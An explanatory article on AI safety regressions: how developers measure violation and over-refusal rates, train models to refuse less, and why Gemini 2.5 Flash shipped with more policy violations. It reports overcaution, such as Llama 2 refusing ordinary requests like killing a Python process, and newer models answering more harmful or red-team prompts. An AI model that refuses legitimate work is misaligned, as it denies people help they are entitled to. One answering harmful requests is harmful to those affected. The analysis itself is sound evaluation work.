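# Releasing AI models that score worse on safety tests in exchange for being more helpful

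## What a safety regression is and how refusals are scored

Before releasing a new AI chat model, companies test it on requests they do not want it to fulfil, such as requests for criminal advice or for abuse aimed at an ethnic group. They compare its answers with those an earlier model, called the baseline model, gives to the same requests. A safety regression occurs when the new model's answers break the company's content policy more often than the baseline model's do.

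Some companies have published such a result and released the model anyway. Google did so in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose text answers broke policy more often than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 8.7 percentage points, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025). A developer could comply with a ban on all such releases by offering a model that refuses every request, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Developers who train a model to refuse less usually want it to stop refusing people who asked for nothing wrong. Judging whether a release is reasonable therefore requires measuring both how often the model breaks policy and how often it refuses harmless requests.

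### Two kinds of error

A request is either harmful or legitimate, and the model either answers it or refuses. Two of the four possible outcomes are errors: answering a harmful request and refusing a legitimate one. A request is harmful if the developer's policy forbids the answer it asks for, so the definition varies somewhat between companies. Google's policy lists child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus.

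| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Error if the answer breaks policy (a violation) | Correct |
| **Legitimate request** | Correct | Error (an over-refusal) |

Each error has its own rate:

Violation rate = answers that break policy ÷ all prompts in the safety test

Over-refusal rate = legitimate prompts refused ÷ all legitimate prompts in the test

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful requests and 500 legitimate ones. The model refuses 880 of the harmful requests and answers the other 120. Of those answers, 70 stay within policy, perhaps because they describe how a type of fraud works without giving usable steps, and 50 violate it, so the violation rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The model also refuses 40 of the 500 legitimate requests, so the over-refusal rate is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. OpenAI instead reports the share of prompts without each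 error, as not_unsafe (0.95 here) and not_overrefuse (0.92). A refusal counts as a success under not_unsafe, so a model that refused everything would score 1 on it.

Some researchers grade with three labels to account for cases like the 70 harmless answers to harmful requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They define over-refusal as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and harmful compliance as the probability of an unsafe answer given a toxic prompt. This keeps the two errors separate. The model in the example refuses 920 of 1,500 prompts, or 61%, but that overall rate doesn't show whether the model is good or bad because it combines refusals of benign and toxic prompts.

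A model that refuses more harmless prompts is not necessarily safer. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a test built largely from harmless prompts that look risky, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the benign prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.80% of the benign prompts and giving unsafe answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones.

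This is good evidence against reading a high refusal rate as a sign of safety. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer makes one particular model refuse less, because the comparison doesn't track any single model as it changes. The 21 models come from different developers and differ in their training data and methods, so a trade-off between the two errors could exist within each model and not show up in a comparison across them.

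### How a developer runs the test

A model's safety score depends largely on which prompts are in the test set. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) gave the older GPT-4o a not_unsafe score of 0.99 on its standard set and 0.713 on a harder set. Once every model scores near 1 on a set, the set can no longer distinguish between them, and OpenAI has since moved to what it calls Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes these as difficult conversations representative of real use, chosen around cases where its existing models did not yet respond well. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic, so a violation rate of 10% on such a set does not mean that one in ten ChatGPT answers breaks policy.

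Next the developer collects the model's answers. The settings matter because many current models can reason at different lengths before they answer. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions of that model, OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most use happens there, and tests dangerous capabilities at the highest.

An automated grader, usually another language model with written instructions, then marks each answer. Al Hasan and Biswas told theirs to assign exactly one of their three labels and output nothing else. They also ran two graders from different model families on the same answers. The graders' figures matched closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but not on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, one grader found a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. Most of the disagreement was over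 answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. It is fairly easy to see whether a model declined, but whether a hedged answer does harm is a matter of judgement, so the violation rate depends on the grader's judgement as well as the model's behaviour.

Finally, the developer calculates a score for each category of content and compares it with the baseline model's score. The GPT-5.5 Instant card has eight categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and gore, and uses GPT-5.3 Instant as the baseline. OpenAI marks the differences that are statistically significant. It also rescores the older models for each card, so their scores can differ between cards. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.904 on hate in the May 2026 card and 1.000 in the August card. OpenAI explains in the later card that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so only scores within the same table are comparable.

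OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards, meaning the filters, classifiers and account checks that it places around the model in the finished product. The scores therefore reflect only model-level safeguards, the behaviour that training gave the model itself. The difference can be large. For disallowed sexual content, OpenAI adds a measure in ChatGPT that is meant to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users, and it restricts such content further for people it believes to be under 18, so some of the answers that lower the model's score would never reach users. OpenAI also describes its test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, as a measure of one layer of protection, and says that the classifiers in its products make it much harder for jailbreaks to succeed.

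A bare-model test is therefore good evidence about the model but poor evidence about what users see. Developers can get closer to what users see with an online experiment, which measures a new model on live user traffic, than with an offline evaluation, which uses fixed or simulated prompts. A filter makes up for a regression only in products where the developer runs it.

### Points and relative change

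A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If a violation rate goes from 5% to 9%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 80% relative to the original rate. The same increase can look small or large depending on which figure is reported.

The o1 card contains a case that shows why both are needed. OpenAI tested o1 and GPT-4o on prompts that combined text with images. The not_unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.96, while not_overrefuse rose from 0.48 to 0.96. As error rates, violations went from 1% to 4% and over-refusals from 52% to 4%. In points the loss is 3 and the gain is 48, which makes the exchange look excellent. In relative terms violations became four times as frequent, which sounds alarming. (The factor of four is itself rough. OpenAI rounds to two decimals, and the true factor could lie anywhere from a little over two to about nine.)

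The change in percentage points is a better guide to consequences than the relative change. If people sent 10,000 harmful and 10,000 legitimate requests like those in the test, the move from GPT-4o to o1 would add about 300 violations and remove about 4,800 wrongful refusals. But real traffic is not split evenly, and these totals leave out severity, since a violation rate counts a mildly suggestive story the same as a usable recipe for a weapon. Relative change is more useful as a warning sign about the model. A fourfold rise from a very low base may mean that training has weakened something, even if the number of bad answers stays small.

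Some developers publish only the change in a model's violation rate, without the starting rate, so readers cannot work out the relative change. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives text safety as −3.9% against Gemini 3 Flash, where a minus sign means fewer violations. It describes its figures as "absolute" increases or decreases, which most naturally means percentage points. A fall of 3.9 points would remove nearly all violations if the starting rate were 4%, but fewer than one in ten if it were 40%.

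### System cards and the over-refusal figure

These figures come from system cards or model cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's risks, and Google says its model cards give essential information on known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. Cards also change after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects its cards and includes addenda for updated versions of a model.

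Over-refusal figures entered these cards after some models had plainly become too cautious. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, Meta's chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It misread a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. The researchers attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. Llama 2 came with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. Without it, full refusals fell to 14%. Meta's team dropped the prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised the model's behaviour.

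By December 2024, OpenAI was using XSTest prompts in the o1 system card and reporting not_overrefuse beside not_unsafe. Developers track false refusals partly for commercial reasons, since people stop trusting a product that turns them away for no reason. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) point out in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* that false refusals also push developers to loosen safety constraints, which can make the model less safe overall.

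A developer that reports both figures can also claim progress on both. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. According to OpenAI, Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests and refuses harmless ones less often. If that holds up outside OpenAI's own tests, a model can sometimes be made more helpful without becoming less safe.

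### Policy change, boundary change and loss of quality

A rise in the violation rate can have three different causes. Suppose an old model broke policy on 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and refused 80 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its successor breaks policy on 90 of the same 1,000 harmful requests.

In a policy change, the developer rewrites the rules, perhaps to allow graphic violence in fiction. Suppose 40 of the 90 answers are violent stories. The violation rate has then risen from 5% to 9% under the old policy but is still about 5% under the new one. The model does what its developer now wants, so any dispute should be about the new rule. A looser policy can also raise a model's safety score when its answers haven't changed. Grading both models under the same policy avoids these problems. Policies can differ even within one product. OpenAI applies stricter limits for users under 18 than for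 adults, so the same answer can be a violation for one user and acceptable for another.

In a boundary change, the policy stays the same but the model applies it less strictly. It now answers requests near the line that it used to refuse, including some it should still refuse. Violations rise from 50 to 90, and over-refusals fall from 80 to, say, 30. The o1 image scores have this pattern, although GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than strictness. The line is also less clean than the word "boundary" suggests. Anonto and colleagues wrote five rewordings for each of 2,000 starting prompts, kept those that passed checks on meaning and harmlessness, and found that some models accepted one wording of a request and refused a close paraphrase. Loosening such a model is unlikely to move the line evenly.

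In a loss of quality, the model becomes worse at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Violations rise to 90, while over-refusals stay at 80 or rise as well. This is the hardest of these cases to defend, because the regression doesn't come from a rule that someone chose and doesn't benefit legitimate users.

Real releases can mix all three, in proportions that vary by category. To separate them, a reader needs both error rates for the same subject matter under the same policy, and developers do not always report both. In the card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reported regressions on disallowed sexual content relative to both GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant. The table scores only not_unsafe, so it doesn't show whether the model also refused fewer legitimate requests, such as those from romance writers.

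## How developers make models refuse less, and what it costs

Training gives a language model a tendency to refuse that grows stronger the more dangerous a request looks. In a simplified picture, the model gives each request a perceived-risk score and refuses when the score is above a cut-off. A developer can change where the cut-off lies and, separately, how well the scores distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

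### Moving the cut-off and separating the groups

Suppose that among borderline requests, the ones that look somewhat risky, legitimate requests average a score of 0 and harmful ones average 2, and that each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at 1, the model wrongly refuses 15.9% of the legitimate requests, because that share of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above its mean. By symmetry, it wrongly answers the same share of the harmful ones.

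If the developer raises the cut-off to 1.5, wrongful refusals fall to 6.7%, but the model answers 30.9% of the harmful requests. Out of 1,000 requests of each kind, it wrongly refuses 92 fewer than before and wrongly answers 150 more. If training also improves the scores, so that harmful requests average 3 instead of 2, both error rates are 6.7% at the same cut-off.

| Average score of harmful requests | Cut-off | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
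|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The change from the first row to the second is a trade-off, while the change from the first row to the third is a Pareto improvement. A developer that reports only a fall in wrongful refusals from 15.9% to 6.7% could have made either change.

A trade can still be worth making. Let N be the number of legitimate requests for each harmful one, K the number of wrongful refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer, and d the distance between the two groups' average scores. The total cost is then lowest at:

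cut-off = d/2 + ln(N/K) ÷ d

When d = 2 and N equals K, the best cut-off is 1. It rises to 1.5 when N is about 2.7 times K. Two developers with identical models could therefore choose different cut-offs because they disagree about K, a value judgement that no safety test measures.

### Why refusal training catches harmless requests

Developers usually teach refusal by fine-tuning, or further training, a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the wording of those examples. Harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and the model can learn to treat these as reasons to refuse too. In an extreme case reported by Al Hasan and Biswas, a user asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process, which is a running computer program, and the model declined to give advice on harming any living being, "including a Python process".

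Mentions of social groups can have the same effect. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.32% of the benign prompts about Jewish people in ToxiGen, a test set of statements about social groups, and 11.52% of those about Latinos. By contrast, Airavata-7B gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study. Moving a single cut-off wouldn't correct these errors, because the scores are too high for some subjects and too low for others.

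The requests that matter most are those near the boundary between refusing and answering. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used models' internal representations to find harmless prompts near this boundary. Models refused these prompts far more often than those in the larger pool they came from. Llama 2 models, which refused fairly few prompts in the larger pool, refused many more near the boundary, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate changed less. Over-refusal rates, like safety scores, therefore depend on the choice of test prompts.

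### Training on instructions and on close pairs

The most general way to reduce refusals is instruction-following training, which rewards answers that do what the user asked. This makes the model more willing to comply overall. Unless the training also includes harmful requests to refuse, it doesn't teach the model to treat them differently. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that too much emphasis on harmlessness produces over-refusal, while emphasis on helpfulness can lead the model to give unsafe detail.

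Developers can instead show the model pairs of similar requests, one to refuse and one to answer. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues tested this on political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026), mainly using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They wanted a model to refuse requests for propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

They first trained it on refusals alone. Refusals of the targeted political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and the average rate of unsafe answers on three general harmfulness tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

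The researchers then added examples of harmless requests with helpful answers. When they replaced answers from another model with ones that Qwen3-8B had written and a separate checking model had approved, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers rose slightly.

Finally, they added the harmless halves of close pairs. In one pair, the request to answer asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy, and the request to refuse asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. López-Ávila and colleagues tested two models on 1,539 pairs that they had kept out of training:

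| Model | Training | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Without pair data | 90.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | With pair data | 87.8% | 4.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Without pair data | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With pair data | 81.0% | 28.7% |

Over-refusal fell by 48.3 and 53.3 percentage points in the two models, while refusal of harmful requests fell by only 2.9 and 4.4. If a model refuses every request that scores above a cut-off, these rates imply that Qwen3-8B's average scores for harmful and harmless requests were about 1.2 standard deviations apart before the change and 2.9 after it. For the other model, the distance grew from about 0.1 to 1.4. Most of the gain came from this better separation, because getting the same fall in over-refusal by raising the cut-off alone would have left each model refusing only about a third of harmful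 requests.

However, the pair data hardly changed results on broader tests. The rate of unsafe answers on the general harmfulness tests stayed near 18% for Qwen3-8B and 44% for the other model, and over-refusal on XSTest barely changed for either. The study covers one topic and two small models, and it gives no confidence intervals. Repeating some of the training runs with a different random seed changed over-refusal on the pairs by up to 6.5 points, much less than the main effect. The same model, WildGuard, filtered the training answers and scored refusals, so its mistakes could affect both.

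The study also depends on a contestable rule, because many people would call an argument that a border agency acted maliciously ordinary political speech. López-Ávila and colleagues accept that where to draw the line between persuasion and information is a choice made for each deployment. Pair training can teach a model a rule more precisely without showing that the rule is good.

Other researchers have tried to help models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by changing how the models reason. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model's reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for an answer it has already settled on. They train a model to explore harmful lines of thought before it gives a safe answer, which they say helps it tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

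### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training makes a model's behaviour depend on what it infers about the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that this works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. As an example, they give two versions of a question that ask for the same information about igniting pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from a distance. o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, answered fully when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when the user asked it to tell them how to do it.

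OpenAI's alternative is safe-completion training, a two-stage method it used for GPT-5. It aims to make the model as helpful as the content policy allows, whatever the user's intent.

In the first stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the written policy for that type of content. The model has to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable steps, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. Another model removes the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy text, so it has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it.

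The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for each. One grader gives the answer a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another gives it a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. Useful alternatives and well-explained refusals count as helpful too. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

Some invented scores show the effect of multiplying safety (s) by helpfulness (h). A bare refusal with s = 1 and h = 0.1 earns 0.1, while a complete answer that does serious harm earns 0 because s = 0. A safe overview with s = 1 and h = 0.6 earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer overviews to bare refusals. But a complete answer that breaks the policy slightly, with s = 0.7 and h = 1, earns 0.7, more than the overview. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly keeping to the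 policy, yet multiplying the scores lets enough extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each.

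In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. In a footnote, the researchers report a small regression on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour and say the extra failures are probably less severe. That would fit a reward that penalises serious violations more than mild ones, but they didn't test that explanation. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety rose by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

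The method seems to make unsafe answers less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, a difference that the violation rate alone would not show.

OpenAI averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, on a scale from 1 to 4 where a bare refusal gets 1. The controlled pair's largest gain, more than a full point, came on malicious prompts. A model could achieve much of that gain by explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives, without answering anything it used to refuse. The pair also showed significant but small gains on benign and dual-use prompts, where over-refusal matters most.

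OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's content policy, so their ratings are a useful check on its own graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with ties making up the rest. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more helpful on risky subjects without a general loss of safety, though it comes from the developer's own study. The regression on malicious prompts also shows that an overall result can hide a loss in one category.

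### Rewriting the policy

OpenAI also rewrote the model's rules. Its old policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the answer would meaningfully help someone cause harm, for example by giving step-by-step guidance, solving a problem that had held them up or revealing sensitive data. A user who asks about the most effective methods of car thieves can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should still refuse to give otherwise allowed information.

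Yuan and colleagues argue that the old rule suited early models such as GPT-4 at its launch, but that newer reasoning models can handle finer distinctions. This is a plausible reason to loosen the rule, but it depends on the model's judgement improving at least as fast as its knowledge, because a more capable model can also give more dangerous help when it gets a distinction wrong.

OpenAI loosened other rules in 2025. In February it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to endorse intellectual freedom, which means the models should not refuse to discuss a topic just because it is controversial. In March it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT and began to allow images of adult public figures, who can opt out, and of hateful symbols in some educational contexts.

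### Whether fewer refusals mean more harmful answers

Two studies disagree on whether models that refuse fewer safe prompts also accept more toxic ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from eight families and found that the models that refused the most toxic prompts also refused the most safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude models were the safest and the most likely to over-refuse, while Mistral models accepted most prompts of both kinds. Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of May 2026 found a correlation close to zero between accepting toxic prompts and refusing safe ones.

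The results differ partly because the two studies define safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, so a model that answered one harmlessly got no credit for it. Both of their measures are refusal rates, so a model that tends to refuse everything will score high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, which is closer to what a developer means by a violation. They also tested different models, leaving out closed ones such as GPT and Claude, which Cui and colleagues included.

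The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on one model. Airavata-7B did badly on both unsafe answers and refusals of benign prompts, and no other model in the audit refused more than about 11% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench. The correlation, recalculated from the OR-Bench scores in the audit's results table, is about −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. A trade-off would produce a negative correlation, because models that refuse more would give fewer unsafe answers. With so few models, −0.38 could still be chance, but the audit is weaker evidence that the two errors are independent than the near-zero correlation makes it seem.

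Successive versions of the same model are better evidence of what happens when a developer changes one, and their results vary:

- GPT-3.5-turbo shows a trade. Cui and colleagues found that its later versions refused fewer safe prompts but were also less safe.
- Llama shows a small one. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on ToxiGen fell from 17.08% to 8.61%, while unsafe answers to toxic prompts rose from 0.05% to 0.11%. The second change is a doubling, but it amounts to only 0.06 points.
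- Qwen shows none. Between Qwen-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, unsafe answers to toxic prompts in OR-Bench fell from 4.30% to 0.16%, while over-refusal stayed at about 0.8%.

The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable. These comparisons don't show which training changes let developers avoid it, because new versions differ in more than their refusal training.

The most direct warning about recent closed models comes from Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They had 26 professional red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) write 726 prompts. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. Ford and colleagues gave these prompts to four models and later to the four successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the answers were. They report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that got past a model's safeguards:

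| Older and newer model | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The newer GPT and Claude models also gave far fewer outright refusals, so their results match a raised cut-off. The newer Qwen model refused more and was harder to attack, which fits a lowered cut-off. The newer Pixtral model doesn't fit this pattern, because it refused slightly less but was still harder to attack.

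These results are weak evidence that making models more helpful made them less safe. Ford and colleagues didn't test any benign prompts, so their study can't show whether the newer models refused fewer of them. Different groups of raters also judged the two generations, 17 people for the first and 12 for the second. A stricter second group could have raised the newer models' scores, although that wouldn't explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved.

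The paper also gives conflicting figures for the older models. GPT-4o's success rates are 0.09 with images and 0.30 with text in the appendix, but 0.067 and 0.043 in the main text. GPT-5's rates were 0.27 with images and 0.26 with text. It therefore did worse than GPT-4o with images by either set of figures, but with text it did better by the appendix's figure and worse by the main text's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor in both formats by either set of figures.

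These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 Thinking is safer than o3, since a model can become safer with most users and easier for a skilled attacker to exploit. OpenAI used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, whereas Ford and colleagues used prompts that experts had written as attacks. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with a different older model than Ford and colleagues did.

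### What developers published with their less cautious models

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and announced that it made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor, but didn't give the predecessor's rate. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the method as reducing refusals "through non-harmful compliance", meaning the model tries to help without doing harm. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic preferred answers that both followed its policy and were more helpful. This is similar to safe-completion training but doesn't combine policy compliance and helpfulness in a single reward.

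Some users found the change larger than expected. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a test of difficult political speech questions on which the model scored 198 out of 200, and takes this as a sign that the fall in unnecessary refusals mattered more than the card suggested. The test measures willingness to discuss politics, and isn't designed to show whether the model also became more willing to help with fraud or violence. Ford and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 are relevant to that question, but they didn't test 3.7 or the effect of this change.

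Anthropic publishes summaries of key safety evaluations for its 2026 models on its Transparency Hub. The summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes a test of political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. This kind of test can show whether a model helps one side and refuses the other, which an average refusal rate would not reveal. A model could still do well by refusing both sides equally, so the test can't replace a measure of over-refusal.

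In April 2025, Meta made a narrower claim, reporting that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. Unlike Anthropic's figure, Meta's includes the starting rate, so it shows a drop of at least 5 points. But the figure covers only contested opinions, where answering rarely breaks a content policy. Without violation rates for both models, it doesn't show whether Llama 4 also became more likely to answer harmful requests.

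xAI's August 2025 card for Grok 4 states a policy of refusing requests that show a clear intention to break the law without over-refusing sensitive or controversial ones. It measures the first part of this aim by the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A low share there can come from good judgement or from a low cut-off, so readers would need an over-refusal rate to see whether xAI had met the second part.

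### Looser limits for approved users

A developer can also set different refusal thresholds for different users. This is most useful in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask the same question and the wording does little to show which one is asking. Checking who the user is provides information that the request doesn't contain.

The formula for the best cut-off shows why this can work. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 borderline requests from the public are legitimate and 100 are harmful, and that one harmful answer is as bad as nine wrongful refusals. With the groups 2 apart, the best cut-off is 1, and the model wrongly refuses 143 legitimate requests and answers 16 harmful ones. Now suppose that only 10 of every 1,000 requests from approved users are harmful. The best cut-off rises to about 2.2, and the model wrongly refuses 14 legitimate requests and answers 6 harmful ones. It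 answers a much larger share of harmful requests, 58% instead of 16%, but gives fewer harmful answers per 1,000 requests because approved users make so few harmful ones.

This depends on the vetting. If the approved group contained as many harmful requests as the public does, the looser cut-off would produce 58 harmful answers per 1,000 requests instead of 16. The calculation also assumes that a harmful answer is equally bad in both groups. If approved users have access to a more capable model, each harmful answer could do more damage, so the cut-off should be lower.

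In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme of this kind in which security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals. The violation rate measured on the standard model is a poor guide to how the model will behave for these users. To judge the trade-off, an outsider would also need to know how the approved version scores on safety tests and how often people with harmful aims pass the checks.

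## Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cards that followed

Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 despite its higher violation rate. The model belongs to the Flash line, a cheaper alternative to Google's more capable Pro models. Google has published the same kind of safety table for each later Flash model, so readers can see how those models scored.

### The preview and the press reports

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 April 2025 and compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The preview's violation rate was 4.1 percentage points higher than 2.0 Flash's on text-to-text tests, where the model answers a typed request in writing, and 9.6 points higher on image-to-text tests, where the request includes a picture.

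Google published these figures in a technical report, where it acknowledged that the new model was more likely to break its guidelines. News sites reported the figures that spring. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, an article on AiNews, presented them as a sign of growing tension between following instructions and enforcing policy.

*Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, linked the figures to Google's plan to open Gemini to children under 13 with parental controls. Google had warned that the model could make mistakes and expose children to unwanted content. The entry records no actual harm. Its AI-written summary gives the result as "4.1% more unsafe text", which most readers would take as a relative increase.

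Google's "absolute" increases are almost certainly in percentage points, because the same wording in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) introduces a table whose column heading specifies them. (Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.)

Google also faced criticism for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model in the family, without documentation of its safety tests. AI governance experts accused the company of breaking promises made to the US government and at international safety meetings. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any such suggestion was "inaccurate". Google then published a six-page card, and at least one governance expert called its safety information "meager".

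### The final version did worse

On 26 June 2025, Google updated the card for 2.5 Flash to mark the model's general availability, meaning that it was no longer a preview. The card gives results for both versions, each compared with 2.0 Flash, in percentage points:

| Test | Preview of 17 April | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Image-to-text safety | +9.6 | +12.9 |
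| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | +30.1 | +33.5 |

A plus means more violations in the three safety rows and an improvement in the other two, tone and instruction following. The tone test measures how objectively the model words a refusal, and the instruction-following test measures how well it does what users ask while staying safe.

The press coverage was therefore about the smaller regression. On text, the gap with 2.0 Flash more than doubled between the preview and the final version, and a slight improvement on the multilingual tests became a regression. The final version was probably not new in June. Google lists the models it ran for the card's capability tests as 2.0 Flash and the previews of 17 April and 20 May, so the final version's column seems to describe the May preview under a new name.

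The final version's extra text violations came with little improvement in instruction following. Between 2.0 Flash and the April preview, instruction following rose by 30.1 points and text violations by 4.1, a ratio of about seven to one. Between the preview and the final version, instruction following rose by 3.4 points and text violations by 4.6, a ratio of less than one to one. The two tests use different scales, so their points aren't equivalent, but the steep drop in the ratio suggests that Google had already achieved most of the benefit by April.

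Google may have accepted the later model for other reasons. Its score on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose from 51.1% to 61.9%, but its scores fell from 78% to 72% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, and from 29.7% to 26.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Google doesn't say in the card which training changes caused which of these results.

The two columns also may not be comparable. Google says it computed the figures with improved tests and that they don't match earlier cards, yet the preview's text and image figures are the same as those the press reported in the spring. Either the tests hadn't changed since then, or Google carried over the old figures and the columns come from different tests. In the second case, the new test could account for part of the apparent worsening.

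### How Google defended the result

Google says in the card that it had focused on instruction following, and that its new models are more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". This accounts for the gain in helpfulness but not for the additional violations, because a good answer to a request that 2.0 Flash was wrong to refuse breaks no policy. Unless the automated grader made mistakes, the additional violations must come from requests that 2.0 Flash had handled acceptably, by refusing them or answering with more care.

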